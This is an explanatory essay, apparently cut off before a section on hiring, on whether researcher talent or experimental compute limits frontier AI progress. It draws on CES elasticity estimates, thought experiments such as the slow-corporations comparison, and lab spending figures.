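# Does talent or compute limit frontier AI research?

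## What is in dispute

Frontier AI research aims to improve the most capable AI models. A small number of companies do most of it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and ByteDance in China. They need researchers to think of improvements and computing power ("compute") to test them. Researchers, investors and officials disagree about which of the two limits progress. They also disagree about where good researchers come from. Some think a few people have an unusual gift for the work, while others think many more people would become good at it if they could run experiments alongside experienced colleagues.

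The companies' spending seems to support both sides. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu about who sets the price of AI talent, compares the signing packages of up to $100 million that Meta reportedly offered top researchers in 2025 with the more than $700 billion that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend on data centres and chips in 2026. A Meta spokesman disputed the $100 million figure. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and the infrastructure around it, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It has committed to buying far more, but two accounts of the same stock-market filing give different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives up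 to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion.

These bids for a few more researchers suggest that companies don't have all the researchers they could use, and these contracts suggest that they don't have compute to spare. But a company that needs both will pay for both, whichever limits it more, so the sums alone don't show which is the greater limit.

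### How an idea gets into a model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the network over enormous amounts of data on thousands of chips. Much of the research involves finding changes that make the trained model better with the same compute, or equally good with less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms led to a 700-fold reduction between 2019 and 2026 in the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

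A change starts as a proposal, such as a new way of connecting the parts of the network or a different mix of training data. A person or an AI system writes the code, and the team tests the change by training two small models that differ only in that change and comparing them.

Small tests are cheap, but they can mislead. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, while other changes help more as models get larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, whose advantage grows with training compute. The team therefore repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and uses the trend to guess whether the gain will hold at full scale. Near-frontier experiments, which approach the size of the largest current models, are the most informative tests and the most expensive. The team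 then combines the changes that pass these tests in the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. Even that run is partly an experiment, since it can reveal problems that no smaller run had shown.

People work at every stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides their work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next). The work needs compute from the first test onward, and the middle stages use most of it. *Experimental compute* is computing power that a laboratory uses to try out ideas, such as the chips that train the two small models in the comparison above, rather than to train the final model or serve users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute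 in 2024 was experimental and 10% went to final training runs. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two much poorer Chinese developers, also spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

Talent and compute interact when researchers choose which experiments to run. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the contest for AI staff, one complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more than a hundred million, so a poor choice can waste more than several researchers earn in a year. *Research taste* is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in judging what their results mean. Suppose a new method slightly beats the old one in a small test. A researcher with good taste might suspect that the team had tuned the new method more carefully, and would run a check that uses little compute before anyone booked a week on the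 cluster.

### Two questions that people run together

One question is which input limits progress now. The *bottleneck* is the input that would speed progress most if there were slightly more of it and the other inputs stayed the same. Researchers are the bottleneck if chips sit idle because nobody has an experiment worth running, and compute is the bottleneck if a hundred promising experiments are waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues list other candidates, including data and the compute that runs AI systems as researchers, but most of the argument has been about human researchers and compute for experiments.

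The other question is why some researchers are so much better than others. They may differ in *aptitude*, meaning how much skill a person gains from a given amount of experience. If two newcomers spend a year on the same team, running similar experiments and getting the same advice, and one becomes a far better judge of experiments, that person has more aptitude. Aptitude in this sense could come from genes, earlier schooling or a habit of writing down predictions before looking at results.

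Or researchers may differ because they have worked on different experiments with different colleagues. Someone who has watched several large training runs fail has learned things that an equally quick person could not learn from training only small models. Some of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but cannot fully write down, so it passes mainly through shared work. For example, an engineer may sense from the shape of an error curve that a run is about to go wrong without being able to give a rule for it. 华尔街见闻 describes Chinese companies as hiring researchers for their "recipes": the model sizes, data proportions and training tricks that they worked out through long trial and error. Parts of a recipe can be written down, and staff sometimes give them away in job interviews, but the experience of having seen the alternatives fail is harder to pass on.

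Aptitude is hard to tell from experience because of the *selection effect*, in which a group looks good because able people were picked for it, not because it made them able. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If researchers at the richer laboratories are better, they may have learned more by working with abundant compute, or the higher salaries may have attracted people who were already better.

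Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other. Each cell of the table describes a world that could exist.

| | Researchers differ mainly in aptitude | Researchers differ mainly in experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled people limit progress now** | Chips wait for good ideas, and few people would learn to have such ideas whatever their training. A laboratory gains most by finding those few. | Chips wait for good ideas because few people have ever worked on a large training run. A laboratory gains most by giving more people that experience. |
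| **Compute limits progress now** | Good experiments wait for chips. Gifted researchers make better use of each chip, but an average newcomer adds almost nothing. | Good experiments wait for chips. More compute would speed progress now and would also produce better researchers later. |

The upper right-hand cell resembles what recruiters describe in China. One told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of general data. Only a few companies have the computing clusters needed to learn this work. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) describes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as increasingly serving as training grounds, whose experienced staff leave for startups and rival laboratories. Recruiters profit from scarcity and the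 figure of 200 is a guess, but it is believable that few people have the skills because there are few places to learn them.

The lower left-hand cell is possible because very high pay for a few researchers is consistent with a shortage of compute. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, explains why. According to the commenter, each team at a top laboratory has a fixed compute budget and queues enough experiments to use all of it. Every experiment a new researcher runs therefore displaces another, so the newcomer helps only by bringing ideas better than the team's average. One comment is thin evidence about how laboratories work, but the logic holds even if the description is inaccurate.

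The two questions are separate at any one moment, but their answers can affect each other over time. If researchers become skilled by working on near-frontier experiments, a shortage of skilled people today may result from a shortage of compute some years ago. One person could then correctly attribute a laboratory's trouble to a lack of talent, and another to a past lack of compute.

### The main positions

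One view is that talent is scarce and largely innate. Matt Ward, who runs recruiting at Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, assumes that only 50 people in the world can do a particular job well and tries to find them, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* names several newer labs, including DeepSeek, that claim their advantage is talent rather than raw compute. Both articles are evidence that people in the industry believe talent is scarce, but neither shows that it is innate, since Ward's 50 people might be the 50 who have done the job before.

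The opposite view is that compute is scarce and that researchers gain skill by using it. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut argues that compute is the main constraint on AI development, and that researchers build up research taste through experiments, but this taste goes out of date as the field moves. Sourbut accepts that people and organisations differ in how well they learn from experience, but holds that nobody masters taste in a field without experience in it.

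A third position is that the two inputs multiply each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

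Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, doubling compute alone makes it about 37% faster, and doubling both doubles the pace, so labour is the bottleneck by a small margin. The exponents are a modelling choice, and the data do not yet show how easily one input can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers from two versions of its model. The formula also leaves the second question open, because "research labour" can mean gifted people or well-trained ones.

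### What turns on the answer

The first practical question is who can catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If progress depends mainly on a few exceptional people, a poorer laboratory can close the gap by hiring them. Under Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute would need about 6.6 times the research labour to keep the same pace. Epoch AI considers three ways around a tenfold gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. It thinks the last probably narrows the gap severalfold, but that all three together probably do not close it.

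The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If compute is the bottleneck, these export controls slow Chinese laboratories now. If researchers also gain skill by using compute, the controls have a second, slower effect, because fewer people in China get to work on large training runs. That loss of skill would last for some time after the controls ended. If talent is the bottleneck and is mostly innate, chips are the wrong thing to restrict, and where talented researchers choose to live matters more.

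Whether talent or compute is the limit also matters for public compute schemes, in which governments pay for clusters that university researchers can use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them named talent than compute as important to the success of their projects. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed account of the survey, found few differences on this point between universities and industry. These findings are only weak evidence against schemes that supply just machines, because the survey predates today's spending and people tend to plan projects that fit the compute they have. If researchers learn by running experiments, a public cluster also trains its users, a benefit that their answers about current projects would not reflect.

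The dispute matters most for automated researchers, AI systems that do AI research themselves. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan depends on them. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an inquiry inside the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the result as development going about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the report's main conclusions. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more compute, and that AI's own share falls below half when the extra compute is counted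 separately. If Tadepalli is right, a government could slow development by restricting research compute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the main objection, that progress requires compute-heavy experiments however clever the researchers are. In one of its worked examples, where compute and labour are poor substitutes for each other, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster.

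How much compute automated researchers need also depends on where research skill comes from. If researchers learn which experiments are worth running by running them, automated researchers will have to run many of their own, or learn what human researchers have learned from theirs, before they choose well, and the supply of compute will limit how quickly they improve. But an AI system with enough aptitude might need to run very few experiments.

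## Economic models of researchers and compute

Researchers and compute can sometimes substitute for each other. A team with few chips can choose experiments more carefully, stop bad runs early and learn more from small tests. A team with few people can use its compute to try thousands of settings automatically. The easier this substitution is, the less a shortage of either input limits research, and economists have a standard formula for this relationship.

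### The formula

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, usually shortened to CES:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is research labour and $F$ is research effort, the amount of useful research they produce together. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

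When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, which has the same form as Greenblatt's formula for software progress. When the elasticity is 0, neither input can replace the other, as with lorries and drivers.

Suppose that both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and that a laboratory then gets ten times the labour but no more compute. At an elasticity of 0.83 (more exactly 5/6) the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is −0.2, so

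$$F = \left(0.5 + 0.5 \times 10^{-0.2}\right)^{-5} \approx 2.8$$

Research effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level. As labour grows further, the second term shrinks towards zero and $F$ approaches its upper limit of $0.5^{-5} = 32$. The table gives the multiple of the starting research effort for several elasticities.

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | A hundred times | Unlimited labour |
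|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 (5/7) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity also determines which input becomes the bottleneck as the mix of labour and compute changes. At the start, 1% more of either input adds 0.5% to research effort, because the weights are equal. Forethought notes that the weights give these effects directly only at the starting point. After the tenfold rise in labour, at an elasticity of 0.83, 1% more compute adds 0.61% and 1% more labour adds 0.39%, so compute is the bottleneck. At an elasticity of 2.58, 1% more compute adds only 0.20% and 1% more labour adds 0.80%, so labour is the bottleneck.

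Research effort is not yet progress. Whitfill and Wu connect the two with a second equation:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it improves, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\phi$ captures whether past improvements make the next ones easier or harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A factory that doubles every input can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that write the same paper produce little more than one team would. Ten times the labour may therefore speed progress by less than the table suggests.

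Whether automated researchers could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips can depend on which side of 1 the elasticity falls, even though values just above and just below 1 give similar results at ten times the labour. In Whitfill and Wu's model, runaway progress at an elasticity above 1 requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which they consider possible. Below 1, it requires $\phi > 1$. Human researchers could then already set off runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

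### Inferring the elasticity from prices

Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices, because no laboratory has published the measurements that would give it directly. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Suppose its relative price halves. With an elasticity of 2.58, a laboratory would buy about six times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute would triple relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1, it would buy twice as much compute per researcher, and the ratio of compute spending to wages would stay the same. With an elasticity of 0, it would buy the same amount of compute per researcher, and its spending on compute would halve relative to wages.

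The equation that they fit is

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of a unit of compute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and amount to 27 firm-years, a firm-year being one laboratory in one year. DeepMind accounts for 11 of them. The fitted slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute got cheaper, laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which is how buyers behave when they can use the cheap input in place of the dear one.

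But a laboratory may not want compute as such. It may want near-frontier experiments, and these need more compute every time the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore fit a second version of the model, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can afford:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The factor $x$ accounts for extrapolation from smaller runs. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a run a thousand times smaller, $x$ is 1,000. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the result means that more researchers would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

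The two versions reach different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. Experiments became more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If a frontier run needs ten times the compute and compute costs half as much, the experiment costs five times as much. In both versions, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This suggests that compute is replacing other inputs if its price is falling, whereas it suggests that other inputs cannot replace compute if the price is rising.

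Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the estimated elasticity, but the estimate drops from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against raw compute, but it does not establish the alternative, because if both versions are wrong, adding a variable can move the estimate further from the truth.

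### How weak the data are

The worst gap concerns experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu start from a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024, and they apply that ratio to all four laboratories in every year. Later estimates, including *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), give experiments the larger share. Using the wrong ratio is a problem if the true ratio changed over the decade. A constant error would multiply every figure by the same number, which changes only the constant in the equation.

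This assumption weakens the near-frontier version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, even though the regression is supposed to reveal the role of that input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, as a control and, divided by three, as the estimate of research compute. That makes a close fit almost inevitable (the model accounts for 98% of the variation), and the estimated elasticity depends on how headcount moved with relative prices.

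The other figures are rough too. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Company accounts give total staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but the remaining wage figures come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each laboratory was using in a given year.

Whitfill and Wu reran both versions in several ways. The near-frontier estimate stayed near or below zero. The raw-compute estimate varied more: it was 1.49 with only the years from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 with a different way of pricing compute. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is just below 1, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. Rising productivity or something else could also have pushed up both wages and compute per researcher, so they used local pay for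 skilled workers to try to isolate the effect of wages. This gave 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for the near-frontier version. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and it leaves open anything from perfect complements to easy substitutes.

### Davidson's case that compute binds less

Before this estimate, people relied on figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, that implies a ceiling of about six times the present pace. In Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present pace, and argues that nearly all of these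 ceilings are too low for AI research.

Some of Davidson's reasons only weaken confidence in the borrowed elasticity estimates. Economists typically estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Predictions about automated research apply the same relationship to changes by factors of thousands or millions, where nobody has tested it.

Other reasons suggest that the true elasticity is higher. Studies over longer periods tend to find more substitution than studies over a year or so. One explanation, which Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that a firm with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first but eventually reorganises production around them. Davidson adds that very fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. There are also several routes to better AI, and progress needs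 only one that uses little compute. Possible routes include extrapolating from small tests, improving the software around a model, and having models generate better training data.

Davidson also points out that the estimates describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas AI research could also gain from better or faster workers. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a gain that large from quality alone would be hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on what labour can contribute.

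After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited skilled labour could do, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times the present pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Such labour could improve every part of the software, design far better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. It could also run experiments at a thousandth of the scale, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson's estimate is a useful check on numbers borrowed from other industries, but it will not persuade someone with different intuitions, because the two sides disagree about the size of the ceiling.

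Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range compute would not limit research much until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula implies a substantial bottleneck before then. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises about 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only about 10-fold at 0.83, a threefold difference. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises about 316-fold and 20-fold respectively. Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone could achieve, in under a year, what would otherwise take 100,000 times more training compute.

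### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. All three have the same total compute, equal to 10 million years of work by one Nvidia H100 AI chip, but they differ in how much time and talent they have to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
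| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a frontier company | A mix, as at today's frontier companies | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

In Greenblatt's thought experiment, NormalCorp resembles a frontier company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is a company whose AI researchers match the best humans and run 50 times faster. SlowCorp reverses that change. It has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, none of them above NormalCorp's median, and they work 50 times slower. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. Greenblatt argues that if losing that much labour slows research tenfold, gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor. The essay's best guess is a speedup of about 20 times.

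The argument assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, but they aren't in a CES formula with an elasticity below 1. With an elasticity of 0.71 and a balanced starting mix, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 4.1 times slower, while multiplying labour by ten makes research only 2.4 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection using the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop if it lost most of its water but would gain almost nothing from having a hundred times more water than it needs.

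They answer that there is no special reason to think today's mix of researchers and compute is the balanced one. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could also argue that they are already near the point where more labour stops helping, and they would be wrong. Anyone who thinks that humans are at that point needs evidence specific to human research.

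One commenter on the essay objects that present research methods could hardly make use of SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per employee, because they developed around today's ratio of people to chips. A field that had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints would have automated far more of its searching and made its training runs finish in a day. That field is the fair comparison, and nobody has much idea how fast it would move. The objection weakens the thought experiment considerably, since some of SlowCorp's trouble comes from suddenly having to work in an unfamiliar way, whereas AutomatedCorp would have decades of working time to adapt.

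### The argument from history

Greenblatt has a more direct objection to low elasticities. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the present era. Greenblatt estimates that the human labour going into frontier research grew perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, either extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing in 2012 for lack of compute, or extra compute would achieve almost nothing now for lack of researchers. Neither seems true. Laboratories should also have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but they spent a larger one.

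Davidson accepted that this was a strong objection to the simple formula when its input is raw compute, and moved further towards an elasticity above 0.83 for that version, but not for the version that counts near-frontier experiments. Suppose that such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. The number that a laboratory can run has probably not grown much in a decade, and may have fallen, because frontier runs grew too. Davidson guesses that labour grew about a hundredfold over the same decade, or only about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. A tenfold change in the ratio of labour to experiments is small enough to be consistent with the two being complements. At an elasticity of 0.71, compute would have become more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers would have remained useful. This would also explain the rising spending on compute,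 since laboratories have to buy more to keep the number of experiments steady.

In his own analysis for Forethought, Davidson had used the same history to argue the opposite. He reasoned that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed as they became scarcer, and it did not. But more and better researchers could have made up for the scarcity, so steady progress does not show that the experiments were unimportant.

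Greenblatt doubts that frontier scale has this special role. A laboratory with many automated researchers could aim for a final model a thousand times smaller and run many experiments close to that size. Greenblatt estimates that the laboratory would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon recover. Older inventions such as the Transformer also remain useful in models vastly larger than the ones researchers first tested them on. Davidson responds by asking whether anyone could have developed reasoning models, or models that use tools, by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2. Models that small may be too weak to show whether the technique works.

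Both can be right about different kinds of research. The benefit of a change that makes training cheaper may be measurable in a small model, while a method for teaching long chains of reasoning may need a model that can already reason a little. If so, there is no single elasticity for AI research, and the average depends on which improvements are left to find.

### What a budget reveals

Finding today's bottleneck requires knowing only how much research effort 1% more of each input would add now, not the whole curve, and Cunningham and colleagues show how to infer this from a laboratory's budget. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research budget on compute and 40% on people. If it has chosen this split well, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on salaries, since otherwise it would gain by moving money from one to the other. Buying 1% more compute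 costs 0.6% of the budget, while 1% more labour costs 0.4%, so the extra compute must add one and a half times as much research effort. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the two effects must add up to 1%, so they are 0.6% for compute and 0.4% for labour, the same as the budget shares.

If a laboratory splits its budget well between researchers and research compute, an extra dollar achieves the same on either, so neither is the bottleneck in money terms. In percentage terms, the bottleneck is whichever takes more of the budget, because a 1% increase in that input raises output more. This gives a way to test Greenblatt's formula, whose exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute imply that such a laboratory would spend more on researchers than on research compute.

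The method assumes that laboratories know what each input is worth. Cunningham and colleagues note that when laboratories misjudge this, the shares reflect managers' beliefs about the inputs. Those beliefs are still informative, since managers see internal results that outsiders do not.

Inferring the value of compute and talent from their budget shares also assumes that a laboratory can buy as much of each as it wants at the going price. If a chip supplier has sold out, the laboratory would pay more for extra compute, so compute's share of the budget understates its value. Similarly, Greenblatt and Lifland point out that companies effectively can't pay more to get employees who are much better or faster than those who exist. Even perfect accounts for one year describe only that year's mix of spending, so a laboratory that splits its budget 60 to 40 could have an elasticity of substitution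 of 0.5 or 2.

### The experiment that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare what the teams achieve. Random assignment would prevent better teams from getting more compute merely because they were better. They concede that this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. It would cost even less to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

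The third question provides evidence on how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other. Suppose doubling either one alone multiplies progress by 1.4. If doubling both multiplies it by 1.96 (1.4 × 1.4), the elasticity of substitution is 1. A larger joint gain suggests that they are complements, and a smaller one suggests that they are substitutes.

Managers' answers could probably rule out extremes such as an elasticity of 0, at which doubling the researchers alone would achieve nothing. The values in between are much harder to separate. With equal weights, doubling one input raises research effort by about 40% at an elasticity of 0.83 and about 47% at 2.58, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell those apart. A trial with real budgets would do better if it varied them at least tenfold, because a tenfold increase in one input multiplies research effort by about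 2.8 at the lower elasticity and 4.6 at the higher. The trial would also need to include near-frontier experiments, since one confined to small models could not show whether small models are enough.

### Interchangeable researchers

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show where skill comes from. The CES models treat labour as uniform, so $L$ rises by the same amount whether a laboratory doubles its staff or its existing staff become twice as productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a similar assumption in the standard economic model of how research produces ideas. Under that model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI systems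 cannot yet do, no matter how many copies are run.

That change helps compare people with AI, but the human researchers in Tadepalli's model are still interchangeable. The model also leaves out experimental compute, because its compute only runs the automated researchers. Tadepalli sets the elasticity at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and takes the value from earlier modelling.

Differences in researchers' quality are central to the dispute about talent. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of experimental judgement, measures one such difference directly: how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given result. A production function could include these differences by counting a better researcher as several ordinary ones, but it would not explain them. If researchers learned from one year's extra experiments and chose better ones the next, the function would count the later gain as labour's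 contribution, even though compute had helped produce it.

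## What labs spend, pay and say

If Greenblatt's formula is right, labs that budget well should spend more on researchers than on research compute, but the few accounts available suggest that labs do the opposite. Epoch AI compiled the spending of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The two Chinese companies had to publish detailed figures when they went public in January 2026. Research and development compute here includes experiments and final training runs.

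| | Research and development compute | All staff | Compute per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least $1.41 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $2.96 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.54 |

The staff column covers all employees, including sales and administration, so research compute exceeds researchers' pay by more than the table shows. Anthropic's row is the least reliable because it comes from press reports of the company's own projections, and its staff figure is total expenses minus compute, which includes rent, marketing and all other non-compute costs. If these companies split their budgets well, then by the cost-share argument compute is the bottleneck in percentage terms at all three.

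Anthropic's stock-market filing gives firmer numbers for 2026 but a less useful breakdown. In the third quarter, the company's pay bill was $1.7 billion (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), while compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). That is more than the $8.945 billion they cost in the whole first half of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Both compute figures include the cost of serving customers, which must be large, since the third quarter's revenue was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even so, research compute would have cost less than the entire payroll only if research used under about 17% of Anthropic's compute. In 2025 it used about 60%, according to Epoch AI's figures.

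Less is public about OpenAI. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*, but there is no breakdown of the $19 billion between salaries and chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This implies a 2025 compute budget of around $17 billion for all purposes, with no breakdown between research and serving.

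### Experiments and final training runs

The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was experimental is based on total spending of about $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to final runs. Denain and Wu used the same approach for the two Chinese companies and estimated that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They estimated how many chip-hours each released model needed, assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and compared the result with the company's reported spending. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of its estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

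Some of the remaining 90% at OpenAI was spent on generating training data and on training models it never released, rather than on experiments in the strict sense. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for each other, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

These estimates seem to conflict with Whitfill and Wu's three-to-one ratio of training to research compute because of how the spending was labeled. Epoch AI notes that the press reported OpenAI's 2024 research compute as two numbers, $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization". Treating the first number as final training gives the three-to-one ratio. But Epoch AI counts only the run that produced each released model as final training, and leaves out the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. By that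 definition, most of the $3 billion must have paid for other runs. The two numbers add up to $4 billion rather than $5 billion, which raises the share of final runs only to about an eighth.

### The hiring contest

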